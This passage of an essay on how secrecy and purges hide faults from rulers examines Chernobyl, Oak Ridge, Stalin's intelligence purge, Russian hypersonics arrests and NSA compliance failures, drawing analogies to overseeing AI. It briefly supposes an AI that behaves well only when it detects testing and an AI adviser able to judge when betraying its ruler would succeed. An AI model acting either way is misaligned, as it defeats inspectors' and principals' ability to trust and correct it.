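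Outsiders identified a cause that the official account had left out, using data that the Soviet scientists had handed over. Some analysts could not reproduce the surge from steam alone, so they looked for another mechanism, and Western analysts were apparently the first to propose publicly that the control rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. This is good evidence for the value of independent judgment, because the outsiders had sparse data but no stake in the design. However, they knew that a reactor had exploded, and might not have looked so hard for a fault in one that was still running.

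By 1992 the IAEA's advisers had withdrawn or changed most of the specific charges that they had accepted in 1986.

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| They ran all eight main pumps | No rule forbade it, though the flow in some pumps was above the limit |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
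| They blocked the shutdown that follows when both turbines stop | Normal procedures required this at low power |
| They let the margin fall too low | This was a real breach, and more dangerous than the 1986 account had suggested |

The advisers still thought the crew had badly misjudged critical actions, and they were harshest about the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in an unfamiliar state.

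### How much of the disaster was due to secrecy

The advisers gave no percentages for the causes, and percentages would mean little because each cause made the others worse. Asking what would probably have happened without each one is more useful.

If the designers had corrected the rods, pressing the button would not have sped up the reaction at first. Failing pumps or a burst pipe could still have led to a similar accident, because the feedback from steam would have remained. The design deserves the largest share of the blame, since a better reactor would have survived the crew's ignorance and mistakes.

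If the operators had followed the rules, they would have shut the reactor down on the morning of 25 April. The Soviet commission also thought that the accident might not have happened if the operators had run the test at 700 megawatts. But it described how a reactor could reach much the same state without anyone breaking the rules. After an automatic cut in power, a permitted margin of 26 rods could fall below 15 in about an hour, and any attempt to shut down might then have caused the same disaster. The crew's breaches made the accident much more likely that night, but the reactor would still have been unsafe if they had followed every rule.

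How much secrecy contributed is harder to determine, because much of the silence was due to neglect. After the Leningrad accident, officials gave a misleading cause and kept the real one from the plants. In 1984, the designers wrote to every plant but then let the matter drop. Both left the crew equally ignorant. The commission thought the operators might have acted differently if they had understood the danger. This seems likely, since few people would knowingly disable their own means of stopping a reactor. Still, this crew had already ignored a limit it knew about, in an industry whose bonuses and penalties encouraged staff to put production before safety. A warning would probably have worked best together with a gauge in the control room.

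### Oak Ridge learns about neutrons

During the Second World War, the American atomic bomb project discovered a comparable danger in time to correct it. Its plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the kind of uranium a bomb needs, from the more common kind. In the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, Wilcox, who arrived as a young chemist in October 1943, recalls working with uranium that people could mention only by a codename, under threat of imprisonment.

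The physicist Richard Feynman was then at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave some thirty years later, he recalled that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked. The workers below them had no idea what they were making, and the Army wanted to keep it that way.

Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, so Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to see why. He saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution and asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. When they said they would, he asked, "Won't it explode?"

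The Army had thought about this, and knew that a bomb needed perhaps 20 kilograms of uranium-235 and that the plant would never hold so much. It did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective at splitting uranium, so that perhaps a hundredth of that amount could start a chain reaction. This would have caused a burst of radiation that could kill people nearby, rather than a nuclear explosion. Everyone responsible for safety missed the danger because they all relied on the figure for a bomb.

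Nobody knew enough to see the danger, because the physicists at Los Alamos who understood slow neutrons had not seen how the Oak Ridge plant stored its uranium, and the plant's staff did not know the physics. The danger was discovered only because someone who knew the physics went to look at the plant.

Two groups at Los Alamos then calculated how much uranium the plant could safely keep together. Robert Christy's group worked on uranium in solution and Feynman's on dry powder. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes piled up in one room, for example, but not the boxes on the other side of the wall.

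The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman answered that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. He added that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety, as Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had coached him to say. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

The staff learned that slow neutrons were more dangerous than fast ones, that cadmium absorbs neutrons, and that they had to keep containers apart. They set up small groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. When Feynman returned a few months later to check the drawings, he pointed to a symbol he didn't recognise and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, hoping somebody would correct him if it wasn't one. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and told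 him he was absolutely right.

Feynman may have embellished the story. He appears to be the only source for the green liquid, the colonel's five minutes and the lucky question about the valve, and he also outwits officials in several of his other stories. His claim that the plant would have blown up without the warning cannot be checked. The outline of the story has better support. The historian of science Galison (1998), in *Feynman's War*, dates Christy's illness to April 1944 and describes a narrower task, working out how many barrels of uranium a room could safely hold. According to Y-12's official history, *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, a researcher named Callihan began work on the same kind of danger at another Oak Ridge plant in late 1945 and set up a group there to determine safe amounts of uranium compounds in the plant's equipment. Oak Ridge evidently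 came to treat the danger as a permanent problem that needed its own experts.

Secrecy also slowed work at Los Alamos. Young soldiers ran the calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them. They then finished nine problems in three months and invented a quicker way to correct mistakes. Feynman credited the disclosure, although running several problems at once must also have helped.

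### Telling the people at an AI's controls

Chernobyl's operators had been given a rule about the margin but not the reason for it, as the colonel had at first proposed for Oak Ridge. They did not need a physicist's knowledge to understand the reason. In a 1947 letter that Galison quotes, Feynman described understanding as being able "to see some of the qualitative consequences of the equations" without solving them in detail. One such consequence was that the stop button could speed the reactor up when most of the rods were out. Whether the operators knew this mattered more than how many people knew it in total. A shift that knew it would have been safer than one backed by twenty more experts in Moscow who kept it to themselves.

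An AI's operators could be in the same position. Suppose the duty officers who run the president's loyalty-scoring system have orders to retrain it on the latest arrests whenever its scores look odd. Many of the people arrested had complained about their scores, so retraining strengthens the system's false rule that complainers are traitors. An engineer may know this, but a need-to-know rule forbids her to tell the officers. They then make the fault worse every time they try to correct it, even if many other engineers know about it.

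Oak Ridge is fairly encouraging for a ruler afraid of leaks, because the staff needed only some facts about neutrons and storage, not the design of the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, the spy in Feynman's story, was a physicist at Los Alamos, where people already knew the most. But an AI's dangers may be harder to explain without revealing how to exploit them. An official who learns that complaining raises a person's disloyalty score could get a rival arrested by sending in a complaint in the rival's name.

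The comparison with Chernobyl fails if nobody knows about the AI's fault. Soviet physicists had measured the rod effect and could have described it on a card beside the button. If no expert has discovered what is wrong with an AI, no expert can warn its operators, and it becomes more important to have many different kinds of people looking for faults. Oak Ridge is the closer parallel, because nobody had recognised the danger there until Segrè visited, and even he missed the boxes behind the wall.

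However, Segrè and Feynman had a great advantage over anyone inspecting an AI, because they could use neutron theory to calculate how much uranium was safe to keep in one room. Engineers have no comparable way to calculate how much power is safe to give an AI. An AI that can tell when it is being tested may also behave well only during the inspection, whereas the uranium behaved the same whether or not anyone was watching.

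## Removing suspected staff: Soviet intelligence before 1941 and Russian hypersonics since 2022

At Chernobyl and Oak Ridge, secrecy kept knowledge from people who stayed in their jobs. A ruler who fears traitors can go further and remove the people who have the knowledge. Joseph Stalin did this to his military intelligence service in the four years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Russia's security service, the FSB, has been doing it on a much smaller scale to physicists who study hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound).

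### Stalin's chiefs of military intelligence

Stalin's regime shot all six men who ran Soviet military intelligence between the start of 1937 and July 1940, some of whom were only acting chiefs.

| Chief | In charge | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Semyon Uritsky | 1935 to June 1937 | Shot in 1938 |
| Jan Berzin | 1924 to 1935, and again in summer 1937 | Shot in 1938 |
| Alexander Nikonov | August 1937 | Shot in 1937 |
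| Semyon Gendin | September 1937 to October 1938 | Shot in 1939 |
| Alexander Orlov | October 1938 to April 1939 | Shot in 1940 |
| Ivan Proskurov | April 1939 to July 1940 | Shot in October 1941 |
| Filipp Golikov | July 1940 to October 1941 | Survived and became a marshal |

The arrests went far below the top. In May 1940 Proskurov reported that over two years the NKVD, the secret police, had arrested more than 200 of the service's people, and that every manager down to department heads was new. Another 365 had left during his year in charge, for political or practical reasons. Most of the 326 who replaced them had no training in intelligence. These figures probably understate the damage, because Moscow also recalled officers from abroad, which could leave their agents with nobody to report to.

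Proskurov was a bomber pilot with no background in intelligence, but he was unusually willing to argue. HistoryNet calls him the hero of *What Stalin Knew* (2005), which David Murphy, a former CIA specialist on the Soviet Union, wrote using Soviet records. Stalin dismissed Proskurov in July 1940, after he had taken much of the blame for the army's failures in the war against Finland the previous winter. *Stalin's Blindness*, the Washington Examiner's review of the book, quotes warnings of a German attack from September 1940 and March 1941 and then says that Stalin reacted by getting rid of him, but both warnings arrived after he had gone. Still, he had long refused to give Stalin better news than the evidence allowed, and his successor could see what had happened to him.

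### What Golikov told Stalin

Good intelligence still reached Moscow despite the purge. The Soviet Union had agents in the German economics, air and foreign ministries, according to *What Stalin Knew*, a review with the same title as Murphy's book. One source in Berlin reported in September 1940 that Hitler meant to "resolve problems in the east" the following spring. In March 1941 the Soviet military mission in Bucharest reported a Romanian belief that Germany would attack within two or three months. Murphy concluded that Stalin had known virtually everything for many months, according to Publishers Weekly's *What Stalin Knew*.

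Soviet agents inside German ministries were in danger mainly from the Gestapo, because the NKVD could not easily reach them. But their reports had to pass through officials in Moscow, whom the NKVD could arrest at any time.

Accurate intelligence could be discounted on its way up, as it was in Golikov's report of 20 March 1941. The report described several versions of the German plan, including one in which three army groups would advance towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, which is close to what happened three months later. Golikov then concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after it had beaten Britain or made peace with it. He advised treating talk of war that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps even German, intelligence.

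His reports did include some unwelcome news. By early May they put more than a hundred German divisions near the Soviet border. But according to HistoryNet's account of Murphy's findings, some intelligence never reached Stalin, and other reports were changed to fit his conviction that Hitler would deal with Britain first.

### How much of the failure the purge explains

Stalin had his own reasons for doubting the warnings. In *Grand Delusion* (1999), the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky argued that Stalin feared an attack but believed he could strike a bargain with Hitler over spheres of influence, according to Publishers Weekly's *Grand Delusion*. Haslam's *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941* says Gorodetsky used nearly all the key archives in Moscow. Stalin had also distrusted the British ever since they tried to crush the Bolshevik Revolution. A 2013 review of the book, also titled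 *Grand Delusion*, also attributes his distrust to Britain's refusal of a defence pact, its support for Finland and its plans to bomb the oil fields at Baku. To Stalin, a British warning about Germany looked like an attempt to drag him into Britain's war.

The warnings also had a poor record. An account on the website Weapons and Warfare counts at least fourteen specific dates or periods for the invasion in the reports Stalin received, and nearly all of them had passed by 21 June. Some of the agents may have been right when they wrote, because Hitler first planned to attack in the middle of May and then postponed. By the end of May, an agent who had accurately reported the original date looked no more reliable than one who had made one up. Germany also spread the story that its troops were in the east to keep them away from British bombers.

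Murphy and Gorodetsky disagree most about how clear the intelligence was. Murphy considered the warnings overwhelming, while Gorodetsky stressed that even Stalin's best-informed sources often sent him equivocal reports, a finding singled out for praise in Reviews in History. Both can be right if the agents' reports were clear but the officials' summaries of them were not. The officials hedged partly out of honest uncertainty, since the Germans were lying skilfully, and surely partly out of fear, though nobody can now say how much fear contributed.

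A report that reached Stalin with little hedging is a better test. On 17 June, Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, forwarded a warning from an agent in the German air ministry that preparations were complete and the attack could come at any time. Stalin wrote an obscene note on it, dismissing the agent as a spreader of disinformation. If Proskurov had still been in his post, he could hardly have put the case more plainly, and he would probably have received the same answer.

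Stalin's own beliefs therefore explain more of the failure than the purge does, but they were not completely fixed. Late on 21 June he let his generals send the border districts an alert, which reached many units too late. If a trusted adviser had spent the spring challenging Stalin's theory about Hitler, he might have agreed to that alert a week earlier, in time to disperse the aircraft that the Luftwaffe destroyed on the ground. But after five intelligence chiefs had been executed and a sixth dismissed, no sensible official would have volunteered to challenge him. The purge probably did its greatest harm by deterring officials from disputing Stalin's mistaken belief.

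The arrests continued as the danger grew. According to the review *What Stalin Knew*, around 300 senior military people were arrested in June 1941, including 22 who held the country's highest military decoration. The NKVD arrested Proskurov within days of the invasion.

If more people had seen the raw reports, someone might have noticed that the agents agreed on the German build-up even when they disagreed about the date of the attack. But in 1941 the Soviet Union mainly lacked people who could tell Stalin he was wrong and keep their jobs, and adding more frightened analysts would not have changed that.

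### The physicists of Novosibirsk

The Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk studies how air behaves around very fast objects. Its research underpins hypersonic weapons like the Russian missiles President Vladimir Putin often boasts about. Since 2022 the FSB has arrested three of the institute's leading scientists on treason charges.

| Scientist | Arrest | Reported accusation | Sentence | Position in late 2026 |
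|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Maslov, chief researcher | June 2022, aged 75 | Passing secret data to Germany | 14 years, May 2024 | Serving his sentence |
| Alexander Shiplyuk, director | August 2022, aged 55 | Passing secret data to China | 15 years, September 2024 | In a penal colony in Syktyvkar |
| Valery Zvegintsev, senior researcher | April 2023, aged 79 | Possibly an article in an Iranian journal | 12½ years, May 2026 | Under house arrest during his appeal |

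The courts heard the cases in secret, so the accusations come from news reports. SpaceWar (2024) reports the accusation against Maslov. The human rights group Memorial reports the one against Shiplyuk but thinks he was really prosecuted for his work on an international research project. Shiplyuk has said that the information he shared at a conference in Beijing was not classified (Pesquisa FAPESP, *Open letter defends Russian scientists arrested for treason*). Zvegintsev was tried with Vladislav Galkin, a co-author from Tomsk who received the same sentence. Their appeal opened on 29 October 2026, and the court adjourned it for a medical examination of Galkin (Kommersant, *Медэкспертиза назначена осужденному за госизмену сибирскому физику*, 2026). Both men deny the charges.

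Outsiders cannot be sure that all these men are innocent without seeing the evidence. But supporters say the security services had cleared the men's publications and foreign trips in advance (Trevelyan, 2026, *Two Russian hypersonic scientists get long jail terms at closed-door treason trial*). If so, the state punished them for activities it had approved.

Their colleagues complained of this in an open letter in May 2023. They wrote that state agencies judged the institute's work partly by how widely it published, yet "any paper or presentation can lead to high treason charges", and that they no longer understood how to go on doing their job. *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026), an article by T-invariant, a publication for Russian scientists, quotes the letter at length and says that the institute later took it off its website. In an earlier letter, sent after Maslov's arrest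 and quoted in JURIST's *Scientist in Russia hypersonic missile program jailed, accused of treason* (2022), staff had described an unprecedented loss of young scientists from the field.

Young researchers in Novosibirsk met the regional FSB to ask what they could safely do, and were told to work well and do nothing bad. A scientist at the institute told T-invariant that three young colleagues had left because of the cases, and suspected there were many more. Shiplyuk's son, who started his career at the institute, now works in IT. It is easy to believe that a 25-year-old physicist would see the director's sentence and choose another subject, but three departures are thin evidence of an exodus, and the letters came from people who wanted the prosecutions to stop.

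The prosecutions therefore shrink the group of people who understand the work by more than the number in prison. They also cut that group off from outside critics. Publishing abroad or speaking at a foreign conference is an easy way for a physicist to get independent judgment, because strangers can look for mistakes. If every paper could be used as evidence in a treason trial, a careful physicist will publish less, and mistakes that a stranger would have caught may remain.

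The hypersonics case is much better evidence about recruitment than about missed faults. There is no public evidence that the arrests have caused anyone to miss a fault in a Russian missile. Ukraine said in May 2023 that it had shot down six hypersonic missiles in one night, which Russia disputed, but Russia had designed those missiles years before the arrests. Any damage would probably appear slowly, in weapons that today's young physicists would have helped to design.

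A ruler's fear of leaks is probably not the whole explanation, either. Olga Orlova, T-invariant's editor, told Trevelyan that a purge begins once Putin and the security chiefs start watching a field closely, because finding traitors there becomes important. An anonymous scientist at the institute told T-invariant that FSB officers have targets to meet. He thinks they are trying to make arrests rather than prevent leaks, as the Soviet KGB did. Another physicist, Alexander Kuranov of St Petersburg, testified against Maslov and got seven years, although the usual minimum for treason is 12. In such a system, one case easily leads to another, whether or not anything has leaked.

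Ivan Pavlov, a human rights lawyer, took the authorities' decision to leave Zvegintsev and Galkin at home after such long sentences as a sign of second thoughts. He may be right, but on 24 June 2026, seven weeks after the verdict, the authorities arrested another aerodynamics specialist, Maxim Kravchuk, for treason. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026) says he is at least the fourth scientist from his Moscow institute to be charged with treason since 2019.

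Shiplyuk now works in the colony's sewing shop and has no scientific books. He has asked the authorities to set up something like a *sharashka*, one of the prison laboratories where Stalin's regime made arrested engineers keep designing weapons, but so far they have shown no interest. Such a laboratory would let the state use some of his expertise again, though a prisoner has even less reason than a frightened employee to tell the state about a flaw in a weapon it favours.

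### Why a frightened ruler chooses a worse adviser

A ruler could lose good people by accident through careless policing. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* explains why he might also deliberately choose worse ones. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 Moscow Times column about the paper, Sonin called it a "toy model", good for showing how something works but poor for making precise forecasts.

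In the model, an adviser who is good at judging dangers to the ruler is also good at judging when a plot against the ruler would succeed. He can therefore join the strong plotters and report the weak ones. A mediocre adviser can't tell them apart, and since joining a failed plot means death, staying loyal is safer for him.

In a simplified version of the adviser's choice, with invented numbers, half of all plotters are strong enough to win if the adviser helps them, and half are too weak. Compared with staying loyal, the adviser gains 10 points by joining a strong plotter and loses 20 by joining a weak one. An able adviser judges a plotter's strength correctly 90% of the time, and a mediocre one 60%.

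1. A plotter who looks strong approaches the able adviser. The expected value of joining is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so he joins.
2. The same plotter approaches the mediocre adviser. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so he stays loyal.
3. Neither joins a plotter who looks weak. The able adviser therefore helps to overthrow the ruler in 45% of all approaches, when the plotter both is strong and looks it. The mediocre adviser never does.

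An able adviser is better at spotting dangers other than plots. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of such a danger, for example an invasion, that will topple the ruler unless his adviser spots it. The able adviser misses one such danger in ten and the mediocre adviser four in ten. These misses add 2 percentage points to the ruler's yearly risk with the able adviser and 8 with the mediocre one. The better choice of adviser then depends on how likely a plot is.

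| Chance of a plotter approaching the adviser in a year | Ruler's risk with the able adviser | Ruler's risk with the mediocre adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 4% | 8% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% |

With these numbers, the ruler should rationally switch to the mediocre but loyal adviser once the chance of a plot passes about 13%, even though that adviser misses four times as many dangers. If he switches out of paranoia and the true chance is 5%, he nearly doubles his risk of losing power.

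Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, also models why dictators choose incompetent people, but focuses on subordinates' prospects elsewhere. Someone with good prospects under the next ruler has less reason to protect the current one.

An AI adviser would also pose the problem that Egorov and Sonin describe, because one able to spot dangers that ministers miss would probably also be good at judging when a betrayal would succeed.

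Golikov fits the model rather badly, because he was an experienced soldier and his reports contained accurate figures. Proskurov was the better adviser, though he knew no more about espionage when he started. He was more willing to contradict Stalin, and a purge filters people by that willingness more directly than by competence.

An honest critic can look much like a spy to their superiors, because both ask for files outside their own work, talk to other teams, keep copies and want to know why an order was given. The engineer most likely to find the false rule about complaints in the president's loyalty-scoring system is the one who keeps asking to see the arrest records, and a security officer could reasonably suspect her first. A purge guided by suspicion therefore disproportionately removes the people most likely to report a fault, and does more damage than the same number of random dismissals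 would. The people who remain also learn that asking questions is dangerous.

### Whether rival agencies would catch the fault

Experienced autocrats know that their officials lie to them, and many keep several agencies that spy on one another. A president could do the same with AI by giving two teams separately trained systems and rewarding each for finding the other's mistakes. Because he would not have to trust anyone, this is the most realistic objection to the argument about leaks. The rivalry might also survive a purge, since each team would still have a selfish reason to look for faults.

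Stalin had such an arrangement between rival agencies. Military intelligence, state security, the diplomats and the border troops all collected information on the German build-up, and several reported it, so the rivalry worked as a way of detecting the danger.

It worked much less well as a way of informing Stalin. The equivocal reports Gorodetsky describes came from rival institutions, among them Golikov's service, Lavrenty Beria's security police and the embassies in Berlin and London. Their chiefs competed for Stalin's favour, and everyone knew what he believed. An agency could gain little by proving a rival wrong if that also proved Stalin wrong. When state security sent him a plain warning on 17 June, he did not need to weigh it against the other agencies' views because he had already made up his mind.

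Rivalry with the NKVD had also helped to strip military intelligence of its staff. The NKVD made the arrests, and one of its officers, Gendin, took over the service in September 1937. Two AI teams that can report each other for disloyalty could lose staff in the same way, because accusing a rival engineer of treason is usually quicker than finding a flaw in her model.

Rival teams could still help, mostly by reporting errors that the president has no wish to believe. Stalin's agencies failed in 1941 on a question about which he had a strong opinion. If the president's AI misread number plates, a rival team would readily tell him, and he would probably thank them. They would find it harder to report that the AI treats complainers as traitors, because that rule agrees with what he already suspects. To hear about errors like that, he would need at least one group whose members could contradict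 him without risking their careers or their lives.

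## The US National Security Agency: surveillance few understood and a plan to replace administrators

In March 2004, several senior American officials told President George W. Bush that parts of a secret surveillance programme had no legal basis. They risked their jobs but not their lives, and he changed the programme within days. The programme had by then been running for more than two years, and for most of that time the White House had let only one lawyer analyse whether it was legal.

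The programme belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and has had a role in testing advanced AI since 2026. Judges and auditors have described the agency's mistakes in unusual detail. Their records cover that programme, an automated system for checking phone records, and an attempt to replace most of the agency's system administrators with machines.

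### One lawyer for a secret programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush authorised the NSA to intercept calls and messages into and out of the United States without a court order if one party appeared to belong to al-Qaeda or an allied group. He also authorised other activities, which were still classified when the inspectors general of five agencies issued their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

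Alberto Gonzales, then the White House's chief lawyer, told them that Bush had wanted the programme kept a "close hold". Bush himself decided whether anyone who did not help to run it could be told about it, including Justice Department officials. John Yoo was a deputy in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on what the law allows. From October 2001 to May 2003 he was the only person in that office who knew about the programme. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned from the news media that Yoo had worked on it. Attorney General John Ashcroft knew about the programme and asked the White House to let his deputy and chief of staff know too, but it did not approve the request.

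Lawyers in the Office of Legal Counsel normally check one another's opinions rigorously. Nobody could check Yoo's, though it may have looked as if many people had approved the programme. Ashcroft certified it on the day he learned of it, before Yoo had written an opinion that dealt with it directly. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the Justice Department had reviewed the programme, and then briefed 80 to 90 of his staff. CIA analysts wrote the threat assessments that justified each renewal, at first without knowing what they were for. Most of this fairly large group depended on a legal review that Yoo was doing alone.

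That review had serious gaps. A 1978 law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, requires court orders for this kind of surveillance, but Yoo argued that it did not restrict the president's wartime operations. He did not mention a section that allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which strongly suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out a leading 1952 Supreme Court case on the extent of a president's wartime powers. He described some of the classified activities inaccurately, so his opinions did not cover everything the NSA was doing.

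When Yoo left, the White House replaced him as adviser on the programme with Patrick Philbin, another Justice Department official. Within about three months, Philbin was raising concerns with Ashcroft. He persuaded the vice president's lawyer to admit Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, to the programme. Goldsmith shared Philbin's concerns, as did James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, after he was briefed early in 2004.

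On 10 March, while Ashcroft was in intensive care, Gonzales and the White House chief of staff went to his hospital room with a renewal for him to sign. Ashcroft told them his legal objections and said Comey was now in charge. Bush renewed the programme the next morning anyway, with Gonzales certifying it instead. Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, drafted resignation letters. On 12 March Comey and Mueller each spoke to the president alone, and on 17 March he decided to modify some of the activities and stop others. Comey had the impression that Bush had not heard the full objections before, although the president's staff had known about them for weeks.

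The Justice Department's inspector general called relying on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate." The Offices of Inspectors General could not establish exactly why it had happened, because Yoo, Ashcroft and several White House officials gave no interviews. Fear of leaks was presumably one reason. But Bybee described Yoo as "the White House's guy" on national security, and a president who gives only one lawyer access can pick one who is likely to agree with him. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a ruler is restricting access to prevent leaks or to avoid objections, and the ruler may not be sure himself.

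Philbin was hardly an independent critic, since he worked for the same department and the White House had selected him, but he still found the problems. A second competent reader can evidently help a lot even without much independence. If Bush had admitted Bybee to the program in 2001, somebody would probably have noticed the 15-day section, which was in the law Yoo was interpreting.

### How the alert list broke the court's rule

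In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests in secret, let the NSA collect American phone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. Because most of the callers had no connection to terrorism, the court allowed analysts to search the records only for a phone number that they had specific, explainable reasons to link to certain terrorist groups.

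The NSA also had an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism staff. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Phone companies delivered new call records every day.
2. A computer compared the new records with every number on the alert list.
3. If an approved number appeared in the records, the computer automatically traced that number's contacts through the stored records.
4. If an unapproved number appeared, the computer alerted the counterterrorism staff, who decided whether they had enough evidence to approve it.

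The NSA believed it was obeying the court because it traced contacts only for approved numbers. But the condition also applied to the comparison in step 2. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 (about 11%) were approved. These figures come from the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), which includes a sworn declaration by Keith Alexander, Hayden's successor at the NSA.

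The agency had told the court something different. In its first report, in August 2006, it said that foreign numbers went on the list only after meeting the court's standard, and it repeated this in later reports. In its December 2008 report, it also misstated the size of the list as 27,090, which was the count of approved numbers in a separate record.

An NSA lawyer had drafted the first report and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". The main operational reviewer knew that some numbers on the list were unapproved, but thought the description legally correct because an unapproved number could not be used to start a search of the stored records. The court's order had restricted access to "archived data". NSA staff took this to mean the database that analysts searched, which did not yet contain the incoming records. The lawyers and the operational staff never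 realised they understood the report's terms differently.

Alexander listed eleven NSA employees who knew, or may have known, that the computer was checking unapproved numbers, most of them since May 2006. Five were on the distribution list for the reports to the court, though he pointed out that they may not have read them. Other analysts received the alerts but probably did not know what the agency had told the court. So quite a few people knew how the list worked and others knew what the court had read, but hardly anyone connected the two. The physicists and plant staff at Oak Ridge had divided their knowledge in much the same way. Alexander added that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the NSA system's architecture.

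### Who missed the fault and who found it

Several overseers came close to catching the error. In April 2006, before the court's first order, the NSA's inspector general suggested that the order describe the alert process. Operational staff did not act on the suggestion, which would probably have prevented the problem by making the court rule on the process. The inspector general studied the programme later that year but concentrated on searches of the stored records, because staff had indicated that every number on the alert list was approved. Overseers and operational staff met every month until January 2008, when managers decided the meetings were no longer necessary. Justice Department officials attended at least eight oversight sessions, but the NSA found no sign that anyone had raised the matter there.

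On 9 January 2009, Justice Department officials visited the NSA for another briefing and asked how the alert list worked. The answer did not match the reports. The officials sent a follow-up email the same day, and the NSA confirmed most of their understanding on 14 January. The department told the court the next day. The NSA tried to repair the software but loaded the wrong list of numbers, so it shut the process down on 24 January.

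The fault had lasted two years and eight months. Giving an outsider access does little good if nobody asks the right question, and in this case eight chances to ask it had passed. Finding the fault took only a conversation between people who had read the reports and someone who knew the system.

Judge Reggie Walton was not satisfied with the repairs. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), dated 2 March, he wrote that the agency's reading of "archived data" "strains credulity". That reading would have let the NSA decide when the court's rule applied by choosing where to store the records. Alexander, however, had found no sign that anyone meant to mislead the court. If Walton was right to be suspicious, some staff may have read the rule to suit themselves, and understanding the software better would not have prevented that. Either way, the court could not have discovered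 the problem itself, because it heard only the government's side and, as Walton acknowledged, had to rely heavily on the government to monitor its own programme.

The alert list was one of several faults. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records for 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realising which records they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. The following winter, two other analysts still searched for 280 unapproved numbers. After the alert list came to light, a wider technical review found another automated tool that had been breaking the rule since May 2006. Walton concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether it was complying.

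He let the agency keep collecting records but barred its analysts from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved each case or someone's life was in imminent danger. He also required the government to finish its review, explain what the programme had achieved and test its technical repairs before it could ask for regular access again. The remedy was clever because the NSA had to understand its own system to regain full use of it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the review, which the agency carried out by July 2009, revealed serious breaches of the rules. It missed several others, which the agency reported to the court in September (Homan and Kincaid, 2014).

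Secrecy was only part of the problem. Alexander wrote that the NSA's staff had always been open with their overseers, and much of the trouble came from a complicated system that nobody was required to understand as a whole. Secrecy made the fault harder to find mainly because it kept outsiders from reading the reports. An outside lawyer who read them might have asked how the agency could have approved so many numbers.

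The alert list was also much simpler than a modern AI. It was a list of phone numbers, and anyone could have exposed the fault by comparing it with the list of approvals. The false rule about complaints in the president's loyalty-scoring system does not appear on any list, so an engineer would have to suspect it and design a test to find it.

### A plan to automate the administrators

System administrators set up and maintain an organisation's computers, so they often have access to nearly everything on them. Edward Snowden did this work for the NSA as a contractor in Hawaii. By the Defense Department's count, he took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, and he gave many of them to journalists.

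In August 2013 Alexander told a security conference that the NSA was cutting its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90%. Automated technology would take over most of their work, such as moving data and securing networks, which he thought machines could probably do better. Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* reports him saying that the effort began before the leaks and that they made it more urgent. Fear of leaks was not his only motive, since he also hoped for faster networks. But the plan closely resembles the step in the argument from leaks where a frightened ruler gives his staff's work to a machine.

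The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that the plan would work in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013). He wrote that computer systems need trusted people to run them, and that an agency with so many computers would need thousands. He added that some of them would become whistleblowers and that Alexander would have to get used to it.

Two weeks later, Schneier's *Protecting Against Leakers* called limiting the number of trusted people the best defence, and described Alexander's cuts as a late attempt at it. The two posts are compatible, because an organisation should trust as few people as it can, but one that depends on a large computer system still has to trust many. Schneier also recommended compartmentalising information and requiring two people to carry out sensitive tasks together, though he warned that a two-person rule can double staff costs. The NSA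 had already adopted such a rule. If it did cut 1,000 administrators to 100 and made them work in pairs, it would have 50 pairs for the work that could not be automated.

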